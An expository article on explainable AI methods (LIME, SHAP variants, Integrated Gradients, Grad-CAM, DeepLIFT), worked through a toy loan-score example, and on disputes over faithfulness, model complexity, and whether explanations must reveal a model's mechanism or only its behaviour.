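# Explanation quality, model complexity and the dispute over explainable AI methods

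## How explanation methods work and what a good explanation is

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine learning research that looks for ways to give people reasons for what AI systems output. People need these explanations because most modern AI systems are trained on examples rather than written rule by rule. Engineers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure tunes them on examples until the outputs fit the data. The result is a trained model, a function that takes an input and returns an output, such as a label for a photograph, the probability that a patient has the flu, or the next word of a sentence. The parts of the input that the model uses, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word, are its features.

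A person can read the three or four parameters of a small model and work out what it will do, but large language models have billions, and reading them reveals little. Researchers have therefore built post-hoc explanation methods, which are separate procedures for explaining a trained model's outputs. Most of the popular ones produce a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Creditors in the United States have a legal reason to want such scores, because they must send applicants they turn down a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers have proposed attribution methods for writing these notices when the decision comes from an opaque model.

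Two claims about explanation methods are in dispute. One is that explanations get worse as models grow larger and more complex. The reasoning, as Sarkar (2022) gives it in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, is that people can absorb only so much, so the explanation of a bigger model has to leave more out. The other claim is that methods which look only at inputs and outputs do not show how the model reached its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, which it says measure input-output sensitivity and not the internal mechanism. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing what the methods compute, which can be worked out by hand for a small model.

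### A loan score

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the function

$$f(I,H) = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1H + 0.4IH$$

where $I$ is 1 if the applicant has a good income and 0 if not, and $H$ is 1 or 0 for a good or bad credit history. An applicant with neither scores 0.2, one with only the income scores 0.5, one with only the history scores 0.3, and one with both scores 1.0.

The last term is an interaction. Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, which is the definition used in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023). Here a good income adds 0.3 for someone with a bad history and 0.7 for someone with a good one.

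An applicant with both features scores 0.8 higher than the baseline, an applicant with neither. Income alone accounts for 0.3 of this gap and history alone for 0.1. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present, and the formula does not determine which feature should get it. Attribution methods differ largely in how they assign terms like this one.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complex to summarize as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

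LIME starts by describing the input as a list of parts that a person would recognize, each either present or absent. For a text these are words. For an image they are patches of similar pixels, and an absent patch turns grey. It then makes many altered copies of the input by removing random selections of parts, runs the model on every copy, and records the outputs. Each copy $z$ gets a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original input $x$:

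$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighborhood is. Last, LIME fits a linear model $g$, a weighted sum of the parts, by making the weighted squared error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2$$

Here $z'$ records which parts are present or absent in the copy $z$. The weights in $g$ are the explanation, and a cap on the number of parts with non-zero weight keeps it short.

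LIME doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so it works on any model that someone can run. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to find a flaw in a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier was relying on an accident of the dataset. They also named two limits. The presence or absence of image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and if a model's output curves sharply even close to the input, a straight line may not describe it well.

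Suppose LIME runs the model once on each of the four possible loan applicants. Our applicant gets weight 1, the two copies that differ from her in one feature get weight $p$, and the copy that differs in both gets $p^2$. These weights follow from the formula above with straight-line distance. The best-fitting line then gives income a score of $0.7 - 0.4p/(1+p)$ and history a score of $0.5 - 0.4p/(1+p)$. The scores therefore depend on the choice of $\sigma$, which sets the width of the neighborhood. They are close to 0.5 and 0.3 when the neighborhood is very wide ($p$ near 1), and approach 0.7 and 0.5 when it is very narrow ($p$ near 0).

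### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the change in winnings when they join the team, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. When Shapley values are used to explain a model, the features are the players and the output is the winnings.

The loan applicant has two features, which can be added in two orders. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.3, and history then raises it from 0.5 to 1.0, a contribution of 0.5. If history comes first, it contributes 0.1 and income contributes 0.7. On average, income contributes 0.5 and history contributes 0.3. These add up to 0.8, the whole gap from the baseline, with the interaction split equally between the two features.

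For a feature $i$ in a model with $n$ features, the same recipe reads

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[f(B_R \text{ with } i) - f(B_R)\right]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $R$ in which the features can join. $B_R$ is the group of features that join before $i$ in the order $R$, and $f(B_R)$ is the output with only that group present.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this formula. They justified it by showing that, among explanations that sum feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much whatever the other inputs are. They also showed that LIME's weighted regression produces Shapley values if its distance weights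 are replaced with a particular other set. This gives a practical shortcut, Kernel SHAP, which is useful because the number of possible groups of features doubles with each added feature.

The uniqueness holds only once we define what "absent" means, since most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP handles a missing input by averaging over data. Suppose half the bank's customers have a good income, half have a good history, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 0.5, and the same applicant's SHAP scores are 0.3 and 0.2, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 under the bare baseline. Both pairs are valid, but the SHAP scores compare her with the average customer, while the baseline scores compare her with someone who has neither a good income nor a good history.

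Correlated features make the choice harder. Suppose half the customers have both a good income and a good history, and the other half have neither. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over customers who match the features already known. A good income then implies a good history, so the two features share the credit equally, at 0.2 each. Software often uses a simpler approximation that treats features as independent. This gives 0.25 and 0.15, but it involves running the model on customers with a good income and a bad history, and this bank has none. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) warn about such unrealistic cases in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*.

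Salih and colleagues also trained four different models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP's rankings of the features agreed only in part. Body mass index came third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. These differences don't necessarily count against SHAP, since they may reflect how much each model relies on body mass index. But because SHAP scores describe a model, it is a mistake to read them as facts about heart disease.

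### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient of a model, or its slope, is how fast the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. For an applicant with $I = 1$ and a good history ($H = 1$), the loan score's slope in income is $0.3 + 0.4H = 0.7$, and its slope in history is $0.1 + 0.4I = 0.5$. (This treats $I$ and $H$ as if they could take values between 0 and 1.) A common attribution, "gradient times input", multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 0.7 and 0.5 here. The sum is 1.2, which exceeds the gap of 0.8 by 0.4 because each slope includes the entire interaction, so the method counts it twice.

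Slopes can also miss an effect altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 only because $x$ moved from 0 to 2.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up slopes along the whole straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

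$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 on half the path and 0 on the other half, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ its full credit of 1. In the loan example, the income slope is $0.3 + 0.4\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, which averages to 0.5, and the history slope averages to 0.3. The credits that Integrated Gradients assigns always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For images, they suggest a black picture as the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing 20 to 300 gradients.

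Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in the loan example, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function "the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$", with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full credit of 1 because $x_1$ is the smaller all along the straight path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

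Integrated Gradients scores depend only on the function the network computes, even though computing a gradient normally takes access to the network's parameters. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions, however different their internals. For the second disputed claim, Integrated Gradients therefore belongs in the same group as LIME and SHAP.

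*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of the same name for image networks, which uses an internal layer of the network, the last convolutional one. The method measures how steeply the score for a class, such as "dog", changes with each activation in that layer's feature maps (each a grid of activations for one visual pattern), and averages these slopes to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse heat map of the image regions that favor the class.

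The methods that assign scores to the loan applicant's features come out as follows.

| Method | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with $p = 1/2$ | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.933 |
| Shapley values, baseline with neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| SHAP, against the average customer (unrelated features) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

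*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proved that LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all fit a linear function to the model near one input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit, so they can give different explanations of the same prediction without any arithmetic mistake. This framework does not include Grad-CAM.

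### Faithfulness and plausibility

If several methods give different scores for the same output, choosing the best explanation requires a standard. The two criteria that people most often confuse are faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

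Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would misrepresent how the model works. They conclude that neither users' performance nor human judgments of quality can establish faithfulness. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, people would have to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

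"Faithful" has at least two meanings, and which one should matter is itself disputed. Shanklin and colleagues mean accuracy about the model's behavior for a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests a behavioral definition by giving an observer the model's answer with and without the explanation and checking whether the explanation helps the observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is concerned with the mechanism, the internal steps by which the model turns an input into an output. It counts an explanation as unfaithful if it fails to capture the intermediate computations that influenced the answer. In the loan score example, one bank's computer might evaluate the formula, and another's might look the answer up in a table with four rows. The Shapley values are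 0.5 and 0.3 for both, so they summarize the behavior of both equally well but contain no information about which mechanism each computer uses.

Post-hoc methods can explain either a model's behavior or its mechanism. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes post-hoc methods that treat the model as a black box, such as LIME and SHAP, from those that inspect its intermediate representations. The second group includes much of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as analyzing a network's internals to explain how it converts inputs into outputs.

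Someone who settles on behavior still has to choose a measure. Infidelity, one that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution scores predict when features change and the change that occurs. For the loan applicant, removing only the income lowers the score by 0.7, and removing only the history lowers it by 0.5. Gradient times input predicts both drops exactly, while the Shapley values are off by 0.2 each time. Removing both features together lowers the score by 0.8, which the Shapley values predict exactly and gradient times input misses by 0.4. Which explanation is more faithful by this measure therefore depends on which removals the evaluator tries.

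Other measures check a selected set of features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only those features are kept, so a small drop is good, and comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed, so a large drop is good. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves some choices open and that the use of the explanation has to justify those choices. A loan notice and a debugging session may call for different measures. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation that simplifies a model must deviate from it somewhere, so they propose judging the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of input.

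Faithfulness is only one of the qualities people want in an explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, sorted the mathematical definitions in the literature and found that almost all fell under four headings. Besides faithfulness, these were robustness (similar inputs should get similar explanations), compactness (the explanation should take little effort to follow) and homogeneity (quality should not vary between groups of people). Compactness can conflict with faithfulness, because a model that draws evenly on 500 features will have either a long explanation or an inaccurate one. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure how widely an attribution spreads credit across features. The value is lowest when one feature gets all the credit and highest when all features share it equally.

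### What makes a model complex

The first disputed claim is that complex models are harder to explain, but "complexity" is even less clearly defined than "faithfulness". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) notes that the literature often treats model complexity and lack of interpretability as the same thing. If they are the same, the claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it. A meaningful test requires a measure of complexity that is defined without reference to explanation.

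There are several measures of model complexity. The most common is size, meaning the number of parameters or the number of layers (depth). Another is the number of inputs the model uses. A third is how much the inputs interact, which *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) measures as the share of the output's variance that the features' separate effects cannot account for. In the loan score, that share is about 11% if the four types of applicant are equally common, although the interaction accounts for half of the gap from the baseline for the applicant with both advantages. A fourth measure is the length of the shortest description of the function. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) informally applies a similar idea to problems, treating a problem as only as complex as the simplest model that captures it to the desired accuracy.

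A function can be complex by one of these measures and simple by another. A score that adds up 1,000 separately weighted inputs is complex by number of inputs but has no interactions. SHAP describes it exactly, though few people would want to read a list of 1,000 contributions. A function that returns 1 if an odd number of 1,000 switches are on is about as simple as a function can be by description, since one sentence defines it. But it is as complex as a function can be by interaction, because the effect of flipping any switch depends on all the others. When the switches are set at random, their separate effects explain none of the variance.

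Another problem with size is that it measures what a model could do rather than what it does after training. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes expressive capacity, the most complicated function an architecture can represent, from effective complexity, the complexity of the function once training has fixed the parameters. In the paper's example, $ax^2 + bx + c$ can represent curves, but if training ends with $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$, the result is the straight line $x + 1$. The paper reports a series of studies which found that the effective complexity of trained deep networks may be much lower than their capacity.

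This bears on Sarkar's argument, which measures complexity by the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters might have learned only the function $x + 1$, and that short formula would describe its behavior perfectly. Adding parameters makes behavior harder to explain only if the learned function also gets more complicated. Sarkar's reasoning is more defensible as a point about mechanism. He counts anything short of a complete list of parameters and activations as a loss of information about how the model made a prediction, and that list gets longer with every added parameter, whatever the network has learned.

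## Whether an explanation must show the mechanism or only the behaviour

Much of the argument over explanation methods turns on whether an explanation has to capture the mechanism or only the behavior. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of tiny networks that makes the disagreement concrete. Both consist of units called ReLUs, which return a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0:

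$$f(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The network $f$ subtracts 1 after the unit for $x_1$, and $g$ subtracts it before. Their internal values differ whenever $x_1$ is below 1, but both networks then output 0, so their outputs match on every input. For example, both output 1 at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$.

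Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 in both networks. The output stays at 0 for the first half of the path from the baseline, then rises with a slope of 1 in $x_1$ and −1 in $x_2$. These slopes depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it.

DeepLIFT, another attribution method, does use the internals. It passes credit backward through the network, unit by unit, in proportion to how far each unit's value differs from its baseline value. In $f$, the input to the last unit rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) but its output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves each contribution, and 3 and −1 become 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the last unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the contributions stay at 2 and −1.

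### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT because it can give different attributions to networks with identical outputs. They call the requirement that such networks get identical attributions "implementation invariance", and they give two reasons for it. First, attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, and this task is defined without reference to how the network is built. Second, when a network has more parameters than it needs, training may settle on either of two parameter settings that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they think it undesirable for the scores to depend on which one it reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the requirement on similar grounds, arguing that without it, scores may reflect unimportant aspects of the network's structure.

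*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that methods which only query a model meet the requirement automatically, because they use no details of the implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that meet it.

Someone who wants to know the mechanism will object to the word "unimportant", because they are asking where the network subtracts the 1. A method that must give $f$ and $g$ the same scores can't answer that question. This follows from the definition, so it needs no experiment. But a method can be sensitive to a network's internals and still reveal very little about them. DeepLIFT's scores differ between the two networks, but nobody could work back from "2 and −1" to the place where $g$ subtracts 1.

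If two networks give the same output for every possible input, each loan applicant gets the same result from either one, and it is hard to see what an applicant loses by not knowing which one the bank runs. The bank's engineers might care, because modifying the two networks could have different effects. For example, lowering the income coefficient in a scoring formula changes the score of everyone with a good income, while changing one row in a table of scores affects one type of applicant.

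The more serious difficulty is that nobody can check every input to a large network. Two image classifiers may give the same labels to all the photographs anyone has tried but different labels to some of next year's. Knowing the steps each one takes might help an engineer predict where they will differ, while attributions for the old photographs might not. So the axiom is reasonable for networks known to be equivalent, but people rarely know that about the networks they want explained. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

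### Whether "correlational" is a fair label

LIME can identify causes of a model's output, although critics sometimes call input-output methods merely correlational. In statistics, a correlation is a pattern in data that nobody has manipulated, whereas in an intervention someone sets a value and observes the result. LIME removes words at random and reruns the model, which is close to a randomized experiment. If the output reliably falls when a word is missing, the presence of that word was one of the output's causes.

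Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the inputs to any algorithm cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding facts outside the computer. For example, in a model that predicts flu from a fever, the input "fever" causes the output "flu", even though the flu causes the fever in the patient.

Whether SHAP shows the mechanism or only the behaviour depends on the version. Janzing and colleagues use a model that returns its first input, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model outputs 1 for the case (1,1) and 0.5 on average, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

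Conditional SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee defined, fills in a missing feature by averaging over the cases that match the known features. With nothing known, the expected output is 0.5. It rises to 1 if we learn that $x_1 = 1$, and also if we learn that $x_2 = 1$, because $x_1$ must then be 1 too. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

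Interventional SHAP fills in the missing feature from the data as a whole, regardless of the known features' values. Fixing $x_1$ still raises the expected output to 1. Fixing $x_2$ at 1 doesn't change the distribution of $x_1$, so the expected output stays at 0.5. $x_1$ therefore gets an attribution of 0.5 in both orders, and $x_2$ gets 0.

The 0.25 that conditional SHAP gives to $x_2$ comes entirely from a correlation in the data, since changing $x_2$ does not change the output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. On their view, the SHAP software was correct to treat features as independent, even though this was meant as a shortcut, and the theory behind it was wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

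Adding other models to the example shows what each version can and cannot detect. All five models below give the same output on every case in the data. The scores are for the case (1,1).

| Model | Conditional SHAP ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Interventional SHAP ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns $x_1$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Doubles $x_1$, then halves the result | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Returns $x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
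| Returns the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Returns $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 5, −4.5 |

Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish any of these models, because it never runs them on cases that the data rule out, such as (1,0). Interventional SHAP distinguishes those that would behave differently on such cases. It still can't distinguish a model that returns $x_1$ from one that doubles $x_1$ and then halves it, because both compute the same function. An explanation can therefore be causal without being mechanistic. Interventional SHAP measures the causal effects of the inputs but contains no information about the steps between input and output.

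Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that causality is the common ground of the whole field. He says the questions people ask of explanation methods are causal, and he treats a neural network as a causal model whose variables are its layers and outputs. On this view, researchers who change an input and researchers who change an internal activation are experimenting on the same system at different points. Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a successful case of exact causal discovery on a model's computation. He also notes that people cannot comprehend billions of low-level variables, so someone has to group them into larger ones.

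### True to the model or true to the data

The last row of the table also shows why some researchers prefer the conditional version. The output is only 0.5 above average, yet the interventional scores are 5 and −4.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object to such implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. They blame running the model on inputs that never occur in the data. Whether the scores are misleading seems to depend on whether such inputs could ever occur. If $x_2$ must always equal $x_1$, the large scores describe something that will never happen. But if a clerk might mistype one of them, the scores reveal a real fragility, because the input (1,0) would produce an output of 10.

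Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on whether a person wants to learn about the model or the data. Interventional scores are true to the model, and conditional ones (which they call observational) are true to the data. For their first demonstration, they used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit, and the other features less, because it is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues say conditional scores can therefore reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, although they concede that checking the correlations directly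 would also reveal this.

They then tested each version on a task meant to suit it. For the model side they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them one after another to the average value, and recorded the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. It would have been surprising if they hadn't. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional score is

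$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

and this is also the amount by which the model's log odds change when someone sets feature $i$ to its average. The experiment confirms that interventional SHAP measures what its definition promises. It is weaker evidence that the scores would help applicants, who usually can't change one fact about themselves while everything else stays fixed.

To support explaining the data, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the values of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of those that mattered, because the method assigns importance to correlated genes that the Lasso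 had dropped.

However, interventional SHAP did about as well as the conditional calculation when applied to an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features during training. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even when the aim is to learn about the world, the case for conditional scores is weaker than the slogan suggests, at least for linear models, the only kind Chen and colleagues tested. They consider "true to the model" the better choice for most uses of explainable AI.

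Whether an explanation must show a model's mechanism or only its behaviour was still an open question in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the treatment of missing features as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. According to the paper, interventional scores measure how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, while conditional scores measure how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value.

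### Whether a faithful explanation must equal the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations are not worth having for decisions such as bail and parole. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and people could use the explanation instead. Any explanation worth producing separately must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and because readers don't know which cases those are, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly.

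Rudin's argument works best against explanations that serve as a substitute model, which is how Rudin defines the term. It has less force against a Shapley value. The score of 0.5 for $x_1$ in the copied-feature example is the exact answer to a narrow question, not an approximation that holds nine times out of ten, and it misleads only those who take it for the answer to a different question. Rudin's argument also treats any shortfall in fidelity as disqualifying, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg want to judge faithfulness by degree. But a high average grade doesn't resolve Rudin's concern about the 10% of explanations that are wrong, because a defendant's own explanation may be one of them. The grade has to be specific to cases like the defendant's, and Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion of judging faithfulness by region of input is at least the right kind of answer.

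Rudin's second argument is that an explanation may match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using entirely different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated in the data, so a fairly accurate explanation could cite race as the reason for a prediction. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

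This is the same problem as in the copied-feature example, with race in place of $x_2$. The error comes from fitting an explanation to observed cases. An analyst who could run COMPAS on altered inputs could find out which ones affect its output. Rudin's example is therefore evidence against conditional methods and surrogates fitted to observed cases, but much weaker evidence against methods that intervene on the inputs.

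Asking for the mechanism instead doesn't escape Rudin's dilemma, because a mechanistic explanation that a person can use has to leave things out, just as a behavioral one does. Anyone with access to the network can always give a completely faithful account of the mechanism by recording the full computation on a given input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and observes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. But it is usually a bad explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Sarkar concludes that parameters and activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation, and compares this to fluid dynamics, where equations that ignore individual particles describe the flow well.

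### Explanations as idealizations

Some philosophers of science defend post-hoc methods by comparing them to the simplifications scientists routinely make. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) starts from the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles never interact. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. An intentional distortion like this is called an idealization, and a good one distorts only what makes no difference to the result. According to Sullivan, the philosopher Fleisher argued in 2022 that feature attribution methods are idealizations in the same sense. LIME, for example, deliberately misrepresents a curved model as a straight line to pick out the few features that made the difference to one decision.

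Sullivan accepts that being false doesn't by itself make an explanation bad, but doubts that LIME and SHAP can be justifiably compared to successful idealizations. Some idealizations fail, as one did in a Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution. The model assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while those from farms spread much further. This assumption saved computing time but shifted blame from highways onto farms, and the institute later dropped it.

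Sullivan proposes several tests to separate good distortions from bad. One is whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs on all inputs. LIME and SHAP fall short, since the best method in the comparison Sullivan cites reached about 85% agreement. Another test, elimination, is whether the decision stays the same when every feature that the explanation marks as irrelevant is removed. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested this, although the sufficiency measure that Shanklin and colleagues discuss comes close. Sullivan relies instead on indirect evidence from other researchers, who had built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. This suggests that neither method passes elimination reliably.

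Sullivan raises another weakness in the comparison with physics, and it seems at least as important. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure, and they switch to a different equation there. An applicant who receives a LIME explanation doesn't know where the straight line stops being a good fit. So although Fleisher's defense establishes that an inaccurate explanation can give real understanding, whether a particular one does depends on checks that its recipient usually can't make.

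### Explanations as statistics

Rudin suggested renaming post-hoc explanations "summary statistics" so that people would expect less of them. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) adopts nearly the same description as a program for the field. A statistic such as the mean reduces a large dataset to a few numbers, and a post-hoc explanation does the same to a complicated function, usually for a particular input and data distribution. People judge mean income by the question it answers, not by how faithfully it describes most households, and they know it doesn't show how unequal incomes are.

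Bordt and colleagues find that many popular methods fail this standard. They say a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive concept and the connection between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations pass because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but the various methods give very different results, so they can't all be capturing the same concept. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured the intuitive idea.

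People make mistakes when a statistic has no clear interpretation. They have taken a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant or, if the feature is a protected characteristic, that the classifier is fair. Bordt and colleagues would rather assess fairness with a fairness measure. They point out that trained scientists regularly misinterpret even the p-value, which does have a correct interpretation, and they expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts.

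Their conclusion about attribution may be too broad. The two versions of SHAP give different results, but each answers a question that can be stated in one sentence, so only the word "importance" lacks an interpretation. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof can't establish which version is right, because it assumes a definition of a missing feature, and the two versions define that differently.

Bordt and colleagues extend the argument to mechanistic interpretability, which also computes statistics, but from a network's internal activations. Its practitioners look for a statistic that suits one network, whereas LIME and SHAP apply a fixed one to every model. With either approach, researchers still have to say what question the statistic answers.

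### The dispute over attention

This kind of disagreement arose in a well-known exchange about language models. Many networks that process text compute attention weights, which set how much each word's representation contributes to a combined summary of the text. These weights are appealing as an explanation because they are part of the computation and software can display them as a heat map over the words. Jain and Wallace challenged this use in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Fu, Wang and colleagues retell the paper's best-known example in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024). A network that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative gave one hostile review a score of 0.01, which is firmly negative, and its attention weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then constructed weights that emphasized entirely different words, kept every other parameter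 fixed, and again got 0.01.

The output did not depend on how the attention weights were distributed across the words. This counts against using the weights as an explanation if an explanation has to identify what the output depended on. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given a possible reason. Recurrent networks of this type read a text in order and carry information forward from word to word, so a word can influence the output by routes other than attention.

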